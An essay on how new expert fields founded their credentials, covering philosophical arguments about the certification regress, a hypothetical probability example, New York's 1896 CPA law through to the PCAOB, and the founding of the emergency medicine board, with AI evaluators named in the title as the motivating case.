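# Who certifies the certifiers? How new expert fields founded their credentials, and who could accredit evaluators of AI

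## Why a credential moves the novice's question to the certifier

A credential is any public sign, such as a degree, a certificate or a licence, that some body has judged its holder competent. People rely on credentials when they have to pick a surgeon, an accountant or a testing laboratory and know too little about the work to judge it themselves. But a credential is useful only if the body that issued it judges well, and a person who cannot judge the expert can seldom judge that body either. The problem is worst in new fields, because the first examiners cannot have passed an examination set by earlier experts. Accountants, emergency doctors and psychoanalysts all faced this problem when their fields began. AI evaluators, the people and organisations that test AI systems or audit the companies that build them so that others can rely on the results, face it now.

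A patient who needs knee surgery is choosing between two surgeons. She has no medical training, so she is a novice, someone who must choose whom to believe in a field she cannot judge for herself. Only one of the surgeons is certified by a surgical board. She picks that one, and most people would say she chose sensibly.

Several kinds of official approval can support a choice like hers, and people often confuse them. Certification is a body's formal statement that a person, product or organisation meets a standard. Her surgeon has this from the board. A licence is the state's permission to practise, which surgeons must have by law. In the United States, a licensed doctor can legally work without a board's certificate. Accreditation is a formal statement that a certifier, laboratory or school is competent to do its own judging. Grandfathering means admitting people already in practice to a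 new credential without making them meet all the requirements for later entrants, as American medical boards have done with doctors who were working in a speciality before it had a board.

### The regress and the ways it can end

Suppose a doubting friend asks the patient how she knows that the board is any good. Her trouble then goes as follows.

1. She cannot judge a surgeon's competence for herself, which is why she wanted a credential in the first place.
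2. The certificate is evidence of competence only to the extent that the board passes competent surgeons more readily than incompetent ones.
3. To find out whether the board does so, somebody has to compare its verdicts with how good the surgeons really are, and by step 1 she cannot.
4. So she needs someone else's word that the board judges well, for instance an accreditor's.
5. The accreditor's approval is evidence only to the extent that the accreditor approves good boards more readily than bad ones. She cannot judge that either, and she is back at step 3 with the accreditor in the board's place.

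In the certification regress, each credential only moves the novice's question to the body that issued it. Step 3 is true only if comparing a board's verdicts with surgeons' real competence always requires a surgeon's knowledge, and most of the philosophical argument is about whether it does.

The patient can keep asking who accredits each accreditor, but there are only so many accreditors, so she will eventually run out. Even an endless chain of them would not help her much, because none of them would bring her closer to seeing a surgeon at work.

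The bodies can also vouch for one another in a circle, and accreditors who inspect each other come close to this. Such bodies would approve one another whether they all judged well or were all lax and wanted to avoid trouble.

Or she can stop at some body, such as a university or a board named by statute, and accept it without proof, as nearly everyone does. González Fernández and Álvarez Osorio, in *Confianza en la Ciencia*, account for scientific experts' standing along these lines. They borrow the philosopher John Searle's idea that some things, such as money, have their status because a community collectively recognises it, and they explain how the credentials of institutions such as universities certify experts. This explains why people trust the university but leaves open whether they should, since communities have also collectively recognised astrologers.

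The last possibility is a check outside the chain. If board-certified surgeons' patients walk well again more often than other surgeons' patients with similar knees, those results give her evidence about the board that doesn't depend on an accreditor's word.

The chain of certifiers also had to start at some time. Eder and Brössel, in *Experts*, an entry for a reference work on epistemology, point out that credentials don't help in a domain that has no formal education or awards yet. They ask who the computer science experts were in 1953, when the first study programme in the subject began. Its teachers and examiners belonged to a founding cohort, the first holders and examiners of a credential, whom no earlier holder could examine. Their authority had to come from something other than a degree in computer science.

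### Can anyone but a doctor tell a doctor from a quack?

Plato raises this difficulty in *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927). Socrates questions Critias, who has defined temperance as a "science of science", the knowledge of what you and other people know and do not know. Anyone with this knowledge would be the ideal certifier, able to examine doctors, builders and musicians and tell who knew their craft without practising any of these crafts himself. Socrates reasons that people would then attempt only what they knew and leave the rest to those who knew it, and that a household or state run this way would make no mistakes.

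Socrates grants for the sake of argument that a science of science exists. People know health by medicine, harmony by music and building by the builder's art. A man who has only the science of science can tell that somebody knows something, but not what he knows. To find out whether a man is a doctor, an examiner must test whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether his treatment is right. Only another doctor can judge that, so the most anyone can do is recognise a fellow craftsman. At the start of the dialogue Critias passes Socrates off to the young Charmides as a doctor, but by this argument Critias could not tell whether Socrates was one.

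If Socrates is right, only surgeons can certify surgeons, so patients and the legislature that gives the guild its powers must take the whole guild on trust. He also denies that there can be a general-purpose meta-expert, someone who can judge who is an expert in a field without being an expert in it.

But Socrates considers only an examiner who judges the doctor's words and treatments as the doctor gives them. He overlooks a layman who, without judging the treatment, waits a month and counts the patients who got better. The count can mislead him, since people recover without doctors and die under good ones, but he doesn't need to be a doctor to deal with these problems of counting and comparison.

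### Goldman's two experts

The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that someone who relies on an expert necessarily trusts blindly. In *Experts*, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice could do better while remaining a novice. In the case he works with, two people who both claim expertise contradict each other, and the novice has either no opinions in the field or too little confidence in them to use them. An expert could compare the rivals' answers with her own, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration, but the novice cannot. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial stock of true beliefs about the field and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it, so a reputation for expertise is not enough.

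He lists five sources of evidence that the novice might draw on:

- (A) the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- (B) agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
- (C) appraisals of the two by meta-experts, among which he counts credentials;
- (D) evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- (E) their track records, meaning past performance.

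The novice can rarely judge the arguments themselves, because they rest on claims she cannot check. Goldman thinks she may still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point the other raises, and the other never manages a reply, that is some sign that the first knows more. He warns that quickness and polish are poor signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

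An outsider can find out about an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias that a whole discipline shares is far harder to spot. It also undermines other evidence, since the colleagues and meta-experts the novice might consult share it.

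Credentials turn out to be a form of agreement, on Goldman's account. Certifiers pass a trainee when they are satisfied that he has mastered the methods they think fundamental and believes what they take to be the basic facts of the discipline. That ties the value of a credential to the value of agreement, and he has a precise result about when agreement is worthless. Say that X and Y are two supposed experts who both believe some hypothesis H. The weight the novice should give to X's belief depends on this ratio:

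P(X believes H, given that H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, given that H is false)

When she learns that Y believes H too, she should multiply that ratio by another:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y blindly follows a guru, X, then Y will believe whatever X believes, whether it is true or false. Both probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same holds for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, if he is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Y's agreement counts only if Y might have caught an error that X missed, either because Y reached the belief by a separate route or because Y examined X's reasons critically.

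The result largely carries over to certification. A board that passes anyone who repeats its founders' doctrine adds nothing to the founders' own word, however many members it has certified. Likewise, an accreditor that would approve a bad board as readily as a good one adds nothing to the board's word. Eder and Brössel think Goldman goes too far in treating every credential as a sign of agreement. They argue that people earn a PhD or publish in a research journal by persuading other experts with new evidence, arguments or methods, not by agreeing with them. They may well be right about the PhD, but it is less clear that their point extends to a professional examination with set answers.

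This leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source. He argues that she may be able to check an expert's past answers even if she couldn't judge them when they were given, because a statement is beyond her reach only at a given time and from a given position. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. For ordinary people in the year 2000 this is esoteric, meaning that they can only guess whether it is true. For anyone standing in the street in Santa Fe on that day it is exoteric, because they can look up and see. Someone who keeps making statements that others can check only later, and keeps turning out right, must know something that other people do not.

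Repairs work in the same way. A novice who doesn't know how to fix a broken air-conditioning system can still see that it runs again after the engineer's visit. Luck is unlikely to explain these successes, because the expert has to pick one answer out of a great many. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who landed a spacecraft on the moon had indefinitely many sequences of steps to choose from.

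The novice need not check everybody in this way. If a few experts have proved themselves, it is reasonable to think that their trainees will have comparable knowledge, and that these experts can also vouch for people they did not train. Goldman adds in a footnote that some experts are worse than others at passing on what they know, or laxer in credentialing their trainees, so it helps to know about the training programme. Trust then passes along a chain that starts from an independent check, which answers Socrates, at least in fields with visible results. But Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". A juror listening to two expert witnesses cannot go off and research their records, and a novice will only occasionally know the records of the people contradicting each other in front of her.

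### The objection that the novice must already be an expert

Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie and Oxford, accepts that people often come to know things by using Goldman's five sources. But in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), he denies that the sources can do what Goldman wants, which is to give a novice who trusts the right people better grounds than a novice who trusts the wrong ones. He argues that to use them that well, she would need the expertise she lacks.

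He argues that a well-prepared lobbyist will beat an honest scientist in debate unless the scientist is also a good debater. Agreement among experts counts only if they are suitably independent of one another, and the novice is badly placed to judge this because good science is full of dependence. Scientists take most of what they use from colleagues on trust, and how much deference is healthy differs between, say, glaciology and computational linguistics. Only an insider can tell healthy deference from the "groupthink" that climate contrarians allege. Turning to meta-experts "risks pushing the question up a level", since the novice must then decide which of them to trust. People who disagree about the experts will probably disagree about the meta-experts too.

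Levy makes a similar argument about credentials. Another philosopher, Elizabeth Anderson, proposed in 2011 that laypeople rank experts on a scale from a bachelor's degree up to the recognised leaders of a field, and said that a simple web search would be enough to do this. Levy answers that in lasting disputes, both sides have excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the campaign to cast doubt on climate science, and opponents of the COVID vaccines could point to Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Such campaigners also set up parallel institutions and prizes.

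The novice's main difficulty is judging experts' track records. Levy concedes that a motorist can tell whether her new brake pads work, but she cannot tell whether the old ones needed replacing. On large questions, even the experts may not know how past predictions turned out. He cites estimates that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. He also cites evidence that deaths from all causes tend to fall in recessions, and nobody has reconciled the two findings. Some people also deliberately cast doubt on the record, as when climate contrarians claim that somebody has doctored the temperature data.

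Levy compares the novice who adjudicates between experts with an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgement on another from his own reading of the evidence. Trespassers are unreliable, and the novice has even less to go on. Levy thinks people really use credentials to extend trust they already have, from a university to its graduates or from a journal to its authors. Someone who starts by trusting the wrong institutions will extend that trust just as conscientiously and end up further from the truth. He would rather change novices' surroundings than advise them, so that the marks of trustworthiness better match actual reliability. His precedents are the trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules that grew up once buyers and sellers no longer knew each other.

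Levy seems right about credentials. A certificate transfers a patient's trust in the board to the surgeon, so she gains little if she had no reason to trust the board. His case against track records is narrower than it looks, because nearly all his examples are public disputes that have lasted for years. As he explains, a dispute tends not to persist where a record is plain to see, so "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". The cases that a record could settle have therefore already dropped out of his sample. The remaining disputes show that track records are little use to a novice in the middle of a live controversy. Levy does not claim that no profession ever earned trust by results that anyone could see, and his examples do not show it.

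His brake pad example is more relevant to a patient. She can see whether she walks well after the operation, but not whether the knee would have mended without it. A comparison across many patients could settle that, and she could understand the result without knowing any surgery. She would have to trust whoever ran the comparison to keep honest records and publish them, but people outside surgery can keep and inspect such records.

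### The more hopeful accounts

Other philosophers think the novice is better off than this. Thomas Grundmann of the University of Cologne wrote his chapter, also called *Experts*, before Levy, who cites it as forthcoming. He is harder on some of Goldman's sources of evidence than Goldman was. He gives no substantial weight to a good showing in debate, and none to success in teaching, because people have successfully taught astrology, phrenology and alchemy. He thinks track records help in a few predictive sciences but do little for history or mathematics, and that scientists check many predictions in laboratories where a layperson would not understand the result. Eder and Brössel reply that proofs, new data and crucial experiments are also achievements one can keep track of, though they admit that laypeople often cannot judge them. Grundmann considers consensus a good sign of truth, but he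 thinks laypeople cannot start from it because they would already have to know whose agreement counts.

Grundmann breaks the circle by starting from science as an institution. When it works properly, science admits only trained or talented people, stays open to different positions and methods, keeps its members in competition, rewards rigour and aims at truth. People admitted under those rules are very likely to be at least minimally expert, and Grundmann thinks laypeople are likely to know that science works this way. Laypeople may therefore use membership as the basic test of expertise, and then take agreement among the members as the sign of the best judgement. They should stop following a science's practitioners if it comes out, perhaps through journalists, that the science has broken its own standards, as happened under Lysenko in Soviet biology and with physics and race theory in Nazi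 Germany.

Fileva (2022), in *What Do Experts Know?*, similarly concludes that laypeople do best to rely on institutional signs such as training, professional employment and awards. These signs can miss real experts. Srinivasa Ramanujan, who taught himself mathematics, was a mathematician before any institution recognised him, but an outsider would have had no good reason to believe it. The signs can also mislead, because someone may have got impressive credentials through bribes or nepotism. A layperson has no cause to suspect that in a given case unless she lives in a society where people know such practices to be common. Fileva also warns that a credential covers only its own field. An epidemiologist's advice on whether to lock a country down involves economic costs and value judgements on which epidemiologists have no special standing.

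Eder and Brössel say that credentials are the only strong sign of expertise that laypeople can readily apply. They add that this holds only if the layperson wants no more than a rough estimate and to some extent trusts and understands the authorities that issue the credential.

Their second condition raises the same regress, which they don't resolve. Grundmann does more, but he too assumes that laypeople know roughly how science selects its members. That may be fair for physics in a country with a free press, but it gives the patient no way to find out whether her board is following its own rules this year. All three accounts have her accept a body without proof, and Grundmann adds that she should stay alert for bad news about it. That policy is reasonable for an old institution that many outsiders watch, but less so for a board founded last spring, because any failures have had little time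 to come to light.

New fields have a further handicap. Trubody (2015), in *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts*, argues that Goldman's five sources work well in a field with what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, a shared and mostly unspoken agreement about what the problems are and what counts as solving them. Without that agreement, nobody can tell good practice from bad, just as nobody could judge a game whose players follow different rules. Trubody's test case is a 2006 seminar at the International Monetary Fund, where the economists Nouriel Roubini and Anirvan Banerji made opposite claims about the likelihood of a global recession. He argues that a non-expert in the audience who applied Goldman's sources would either be unable to decide or end up worse off than before. One case from economics is weak evidence for a claim about all unsettled fields, but the mechanism is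 plausible. Until practitioners agree on what a right answer is, their agreement with one another carries little information, and even a track record is hard to score.

### A worked example

A small calculation gives these effects a size. All its figures are hypothetical and none comes from the literature.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants for a surgical certificate are competent. A sound certifier passes 95% of the competent applicants and 10% of the rest, so it certifies 285 competent people and 70 incompetent ones. A patient who knows that the certifier is sound can therefore raise the estimated chance that a certified surgeon is competent from 30% to about 80% (285 of 355). An unsound certifier passes 90% of both groups, so it certifies 270 competent people and 630 incompetent ones, and the chance stays at 30%.

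If the patient thinks her surgeon's certifier is equally likely to be sound or unsound, the chance that her certified surgeon is competent is 44%. This is below the midpoint between 80% and 30% because the unsound certifier issues 900 certificates for every 355 from the sound one. Learning that her surgeon passed therefore lowers the chance that the certifier is sound from 50% to 28%.

If an accreditor approves 90% of sound certifiers and 20% of unsound ones, its approval of this certifier puts the chance that the certifier is sound at 82% before the surgeon applies. The chance that the certified surgeon is competent then rises from 44% to 62%. An accreditor that approves every certifier would leave that chance at 44%. So would one that approves a random half of applicants because, as with Goldman's follower, its verdict would be equally likely whether the certifier was sound or unsound.

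The regress starts when the patient doubts the accreditor too. If the accreditor is equally likely to be discerning or to approve everybody, its approval raises the 44% only to 49%. If a second accreditor that she trusts completely, and that is just as discerning (it approves 90% of discerning accreditors and 20% of the others), approves the first, the figure rises to 56%. However many layers she adds above the first accreditor, the figure cannot pass 62%, which is what it would be if she trusted the first accreditor completely. No fact about the certifier, from any source, can raise it above 80%.

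An outside check does better. Suppose testers send the certifier an applicant they know to be incompetent, and the certifier fails him. This is a known-answer test, which tests an examiner on a case whose true answer the test setter knows. A sound certifier fails such an applicant 90% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time, so one correct rejection raises the chance that the certifier is sound from 50% to 90%, and the chance that the certified surgeon is competent to 69%. After three correct rejections out of three, the chance that the surgeon is competent is 80%, about the same as if the certifier were known to be sound.

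| What the patient knows | Chance that the surgeon is competent |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 30% |
| Certificate, certifier surely sound | 80% |
| Certificate, certifier a coin toss | 44% |
| The same, and a discerning accreditor approved the certifier | 62% |
| The same, but the accreditor approves everybody | 44% |
| The same, with a coin toss over which accreditor it is | 49% |
| Certifier a coin toss, no accreditor, one planted applicant correctly failed | 69% |
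| The same, three planted applicants correctly failed | 80% |

Planting applicants works so well partly because the model is simple and gives every incompetent applicant the same chance of passing. A real certifier might turn away a man who has never held a scalpel and still pass a plausible surgeon with bad judgement, so the test is only as good as the planted applicants' resemblance to those who would really fool the board. Sending in an untrained man takes no surgical knowledge, and any patient could see that he ought to fail. But the testers would probably need a good surgeon's help to prepare someone who could convincingly pose as a bad one.

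## The first certified public accountants, New York, 1896

Public accountants work for many clients rather than one employer, and one of their main jobs is to check books kept by a company's own staff. A certified public accountant, or CPA, is one who has met the requirements of an American state's law. New York passed the first such law in April 1896. Until then anybody could set up as a public accountant. *Certified Public Accountants* (1896), an unsigned article in the Banking Law Journal, complained that many incompetent people had done so, and that much of the public could not tell an expert accountant from a bookkeeper in business for himself.

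Britain had faced the problem earlier. Accountants in Scotland formed professional societies in the 1850s and 1860s (Romeo and Kyj, *The Forgotten Accounting Association*, 1998). The English institute received a royal charter in 1880 and required a five-year apprenticeship and three examinations. Many of these chartered accountants worked in New York and Boston, so New York could have asked them to examine its own accountants. The law's sponsor, Senator Albert Wray, wanted American industry to stop depending on English experts, according to a sketch of him published with Davies's *Accountancy; Accountants' department; Profession of accountancy; State Board of Examiners* (1896).

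### Why the Regents held the power

Under the act, only people with a certificate from the state's Regents could use the name "certified public accountant" or the letters C.P.A., and anyone else who used them committed a misdemeanour. Uncertified accountants could keep working without the title or the letters. Applicants had to be over 21, be of good moral character, have a home or an office in New York, and either be citizens or have formally declared that they meant to become citizens.

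The Regents govern the University of the State of New York, the body through which the state supervises its schools and colleges. They were not chosen for their knowledge of accountancy, but the legislature probably didn't mind, because most of their duties under the act required none. They had to make rules for an examination, charge enough to cover its cost, and hold a hearing before revoking anyone's certificate. They also had relevant experience, since they already appointed the state's medical examiners and drew them from rival medical societies.

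But the Regents could not tell a good accountant from a bad one, so they needed examiners who could. The act let them appoint a board of three, which "shall, after the year 1897, be composed of certified public accountants". Examiners were exempt through the end of 1897 because the first ones could not hold a credential that did not yet exist.

Historians disagree about who drafted the law, because two societies wanted the credit. The Institute of Accounts, founded in 1882, admitted bookkeepers and businessmen as well as accountants. The American Association of Public Accountants, founded in 1887, was for public accountants. Romeo and Kyj report that a journal of the time credited the draft to Charles Sprague of the Institute and printed his version beside the final text. A later historian, Norman Webster, gave most of the credit to Melvil Dewey, the Regents' secretary, better known for his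 library classification, and three members of the Association. Journal of Accountancy (1998) gives some of the credit to Frank Broaker, the Association's vice president.

A similar bill had failed in the Senate in 1895. In 1896 the Senate passed the new one unanimously and the Assembly passed it by 120 votes to 1. The New York Clearing House, most of the state's banks and many large corporations had endorsed it. These organizations paid for accountants' work and could see some of its results.

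### The first three examiners

The Regents chose Sprague, Broaker and Charles Waldo Haskins for the board. Sprague and Haskins belonged to the Institute and Broaker to the Association, so all three came from the two societies that had campaigned for the law. The Regents could hardly have chosen a board without relying on accountants' opinions of one another.

Sprague was president of the Union Dime Savings Bank and a former president of the Institute. He had designed much of his bank's bookkeeping and, while he was its secretary, had also investigated accounts for outside clients. Broaker was 33. He had learned bookkeeping at YMCA evening classes and had been in practice since 1888. Haskins had kept accounts for a railway's builders before he and Elijah Watts Sells founded Haskins & Sells. The two had just revised the federal government's accounting methods for Congress.

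The Banking Law Journal's sketches of the three men include some results that an outsider could check. Haskins and Sells's changes had reportedly saved the government about $600,000 a year. When Abe Stein & Co., a leather and hide merchant, failed owing more than $2 million, Broaker's London clients were reportedly the only bankers who lost nothing, because he had collected their money a few days earlier. This is the kind of track record Goldman thought novices could use, though it comes from a journal that was celebrating the law. It is evidence of the men's skill as accountants, but an examiner has to judge other people's skill, often in kinds of work he has never done.

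The Institute had tested applicants for membership since 1882, fourteen years before the state did, but apparently not very strictly. According to Romeo and Kyj, its examining committee thought that keeping a reputable firm's books correctly was "almost a complete answer" to whether an applicant was able. The examinations seem to have been mostly oral, and "social chats" made up much of them. In September 1882 the committee reported on eight applicants. It recommended six and rejected one, and the other withdrew.

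Broaker received certificate number 1. He helped prepare the first examination, so he is very unlikely to have earned his certificate by passing it. The act also allowed certification without an examination.

### The waiver and the first examination

Under section 3, the Regents could, "in their discretion, waive the examination" for some accountants already in practice. An applicant had to meet the ordinary requirements of age, character, citizenship and residence, and to have been "practicing in this state on his own account as a public accountant" for more than a year before the act passed. He also had to apply in writing within a year after it passed. The governor approved the act on April 17, 1896, so applications for the waiver closed in April 1897.

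There was a decent case for this grandfathering. Established accountants could legally keep their clients without a certificate, and many might not have bothered to sit an examination set by their competitors. If the best-known accountants in New York had stayed out, the CPA title would have meant little to a banker. But anyone could find out without the Regents whether a man had been in business for a year, so a certificate by waiver was evidence of competence only if the Regents turned incompetent applicants away.

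Everyone else had to take the examination, which was first held on December 15 and 16, 1896, in New York City and Buffalo. Going Concern's *Could You Answer These Questions From the First CPA Exam in 1896?* quotes James Don Edwards's history on what it covered. The theory paper lasted three hours. Candidates answered five compulsory questions and five of their choice, starting with how double-entry bookkeeping differs from single-entry. They also had to define terms such as fixed assets and loan capital. Questions like these mostly test whether a candidate has learned what the examiners consider correct. In 1897 Broaker, one of the men who had set the questions, published *The American Accountants' Manual*, which became known as the first CPA review manual.

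Few people held certificates at first. A timeline in the Journal of Accountancy records that Christine Ross, the first woman CPA, received New York certificate number 143 in December 1899. If the Regents numbered certificates in order, they had issued only 142 before hers in more than three and a half years, by waiver and examination together. Webster, in *Some Early Accountancy Examiners*, counts 644 certificates in seven of the first nine states to pass CPA laws between 1896 and 1905. He says, with approval, that most came by waiver, so the typical early CPA had not passed the examination that the public associated with the title.

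### The fight to reopen the waiver

The new certificate holders founded the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants on March 30, 1897, about two weeks before the waiver closed. Haskins was the first president of both the Society and the state board of examiners, as the American Accounting Association's *Charles Waldo Haskins* notes. That December, according to the Society's *First annual dinner at the Waldorf-Astoria*, he promised the guests that the Society would keep watch over the board he led. He called the Society a "watch dog of the treasure house" from which the state dispensed certificates, and said it would see that the unworthy were rejected.

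At the same dinner, the city's comptroller, Ashbel Fitch, said he had received between 900 and 1,000 applications for about twenty accountant positions. He had the Society name candidates, and he refused to appoint anyone it objected to. Fitch was a novice who left the choice to an association less than a year old, and he offered no evidence that its members were better than the people they turned down.

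In 1898 a second bill, also under Wray's name, would have given a certificate to every accountant who had worked for at least a year before the original act, although the deadline for applying had passed. It would also have required the Regents to choose one examiner from each of three societies, two of them national. The State Society and the Institute fought it, arguing that it would certify incompetent clerks and bookkeepers and that it showed a lack of confidence in the Regents. Their objection about competence was reasonable, but many of their own members must have skipped the examination too. The bill failed. For the year from July 1899, all three examiners belonged to both societies that had opposed it.

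New York later stopped waiving the written examination. Under the New York State Education Department's *Article 149*, applicants must pass it, and the requirement "may not be waived".

### How other states copied New York

Maryland adopted almost the same waiver, reproduced in the Maryland State Archives' *Supplement to the Code of Public General Laws of Maryland, 1900* (1900). Applicants only had to be in practice when the act passed, without New York's extra year. The examiners decided whom to excuse, and the governor issued the certificates. The Wisconsin State Legislature's *Chapter 331* (1913) had the governor appoint three examiners and required them to hold certificates, "with the exception of the members first to be appointed". Seventeen years after New York, a new state board still started with examiners not certified under its own law, although by then Wisconsin could have drawn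 on CPAs from other states.

The share of certificates granted by waiver shrank as the examinations continued. In the first twenty years of its 1916 law, Kentucky issued 182 certificates, according to the Kentucky Society of CPAs. Only 15 were granted by waiver, while 137 went to people who had passed the state's examination and 30 were granted by reciprocity, meaning Kentucky accepted another state's certificate.

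State requirements differed considerably. In 1917 there were 44 state laws, with "the widest diversity of language, intent, effect and administration", according to a passage reprinted in the Journal of Accountancy. The national institute, a descendant of Broaker's Association, offered the states its own examination questions. By 1952 every state used its examination, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *CPA credential delivers high value* (2016). The common examination made certificates comparable across states, but any fault in the questions affected every state.

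Legal protection of the title helped the states fend off rivals. A private body, the National Association of Certified Public Accountants, had more than 3,000 members by 1923. That year, Freschi heard a case in a New York court against one of them for putting "C.P.A. (N.A.)" after his name without a certificate from the Regents. The power to forbid imitations partly answers Levy's worry about parallel institutions with their own credentials, though a state can protect a bad credential as easily as a good one.

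### Auditors who checked each other

The examiners answered to almost no one but the state government. NASBA (2007), a history by the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy, explains that a board exists only by state law and that the governor appoints its members. The boards formed the association, which has no power over them. For most of the twentieth century, a client who doubted a board could complain to politicians but had no higher body of experts to ask.

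Entry examinations also do not measure an accountant's later work. In an audit, an independent auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. In the late 1970s the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants began a programme of peer review, in which one firm examined another's methods and a sample of its audits. The firm under review chose and paid its reviewer. Haberman, in *National Association of State Boards of Accountancy*, notes that state boards, too, can require peer review before they renew a licence. Firms that review each other know what to look for, but they have reasons to be lenient, because a harsh reviewer may be the next to face review.

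Enron's collapse badly damaged the credibility of this arrangement. Enron, a Houston energy company that had overstated its profits for years, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In January 2002 Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, which Deloitte & Touche had carried out. This was Andersen's last clean report, and it came from the successor to Haskins & Sells, a firm that one of the first three examiners had founded. Enron's fraud doesn't prove that Deloitte was careless, since peer reviewers looked at a firm's system as a whole and sampled only some of its audits. But investors could see that a firm could pass peer review and still miss, or tolerate, a fraud on this scale.

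### The PCAOB inspects audits

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). Firms that audit companies with publicly traded shares must register with it. Its inspectors visit the firms and read the files of selected audits to check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. Some people now propose a similar body for auditors of AI developers.

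The 1896 act required all New York examiners after 1897 to be CPAs. Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, allows only two of the PCAOB's five members to be or to have been CPAs. Congress took control of inspections away from the profession, but most inspectors are still experienced auditors, because a lawyer reading an audit file could not easily tell what was missing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, appoints the PCAOB's members, can remove them, and approves its rules and budget. The SEC answers to Congress and the courts.

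The PCAOB's staff reported that in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024, the auditor had given an opinion without enough evidence to support it, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The PCAOB deliberately picks many audits it considers risky, so these figures don't estimate the rate for all audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. Still, the public had gotten no comparable figures from clean peer reviews.

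A check of this kind can also lose political support. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and Congress left it out of the version it enacted in July. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that month, and the SEC appointed a successor in January 2026.

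### What the later checks leave open about the founders

In the 1890s, New York settled by law who certified the certifiers. The examiners got their authority from the Regents, who got theirs from the legislature. The law determined who could use the title, but not whether they deserved it. To judge that, a banker had to rely on what he had seen accountants do, such as recovering money or exposing a thief. Such evidence is useful, but it builds up slowly and covers only some kinds of work. A banker would notice a recovered debt, but he might never learn of a fraud his auditor had missed.

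Inspection of actual audits comes closer to the outside check that a novice needs, but it began more than a century after the first certificates, when no member of the founding cohort was alive. By then CPAs had sat examinations that the founders could skip, and they worked under rules that did not exist in 1896. Inspection results from 2024, including the bad ones, are therefore no evidence of how well the Regents chose.

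Uncertified accountants could legally go on practising, so New York had certified and uncertified accountants working at the same time. Someone could have tested the credential by comparing how often each group's clients later discovered errors or thefts that the accountant should have caught. The comparison would have been messy, because large banks probably hired the better-known accountants. None of the early accounts of the law mentions anyone attempting it.

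The survival of founders' firms such as Haskins & Sells, which grew into Deloitte, is limited evidence that the first CPAs were able, because people remember the firms that succeeded. Less able accountants may have entered by the same waiver and left no trace. Competent CPAs in 1950 are also compatible with a founding cohort of very mixed ability, because each new group of examiners could learn from practice and from failures that courts and creditors exposed.

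## Emergency medicine's first board certification, 1976 to 1988

American emergency physicians set up their certificate eighty years after New York's accountants did. They had no statute behind them, and few had formal training in emergency medicine, because hospitals had only recently begun to offer it. Unlike the accountants, they ran a comparison of known groups before certifying anyone. They gave the examination to doctors and students whose relative skill they thought they already knew, and checked whether the more skilled groups scored higher.

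A US specialty board is a private body of doctors that examines other doctors in one branch of medicine and certifies those who pass. Most boards now examine only doctors who have completed a residency, several years of supervised hospital work in the specialty after medical school.

Ophthalmologists founded the first specialty board. Until then, according to Melanson, Sexton and Heller (1996), *Use of Practice Tracks in the Medical Specialties*, any medical graduate could call himself an eye specialist. They date the board to 1917, though the title of its official history gives 1916. The founders planned an examination and educational requirements, with allowances for doctors who already had experience with eye patients. One founder, Myles Standish, stressed that the examination would remain voluntary. Four more specialties had boards by 1933, when the boards formed the umbrella body now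 called the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS). A new board needs ABMS recognition to have the same standing as the older ones.

### A board without a recognised specialty

In the mid-twentieth century, many hospitals put their emergency rooms in the basement and staffed them with anyone from interns to dermatologists, according to the *History* of the American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM). During the 1960s some physicians left their practices to work in emergency departments full time. Their professional association, the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), formed a committee in the early 1970s to work out standards for a certificate and incorporated ABEM in 1976.

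According to ABEM, the board applied to the ABMS for recognition the year it was incorporated, but the ABMS turned it down despite support from the American Medical Association's education council. ACEP Now's *The Long Road to the Recognition of Emergency Medicine* (2018) puts the vote at 100 to 5 against. Before the vote, emergency physicians had visited all 22 existing boards to make their case. One hard question they faced was how they could guarantee that other specialties could keep training residents in the emergency department. In the big teaching hospitals, other departments ran the emergency room and regarded it as theirs.

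This account comes from an interview with Benson Munger, ABEM's first executive director, in the college's own magazine, so it is probably unfair to the other side. But if it is even roughly right, the 100 votes were poor evidence about emergency physicians' competence. Surgeons and internists could judge parts of the work better than any layperson, but they also had something to lose.

After the defeat, about 13 boards met with the emergency physicians, and at first they only repeated the old arguments. Then John Wiegenstein, a founder of ACEP, asked each participant how much time an emergency residency should devote to that participant's specialty. The answers added up to 15 years. No one could train for that long, so the group had to discuss which parts of each specialty an emergency physician needed. The discussion led to a compromise called a conjoint board, under which ABEM would work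 like any other board but other specialties would have seats on it.

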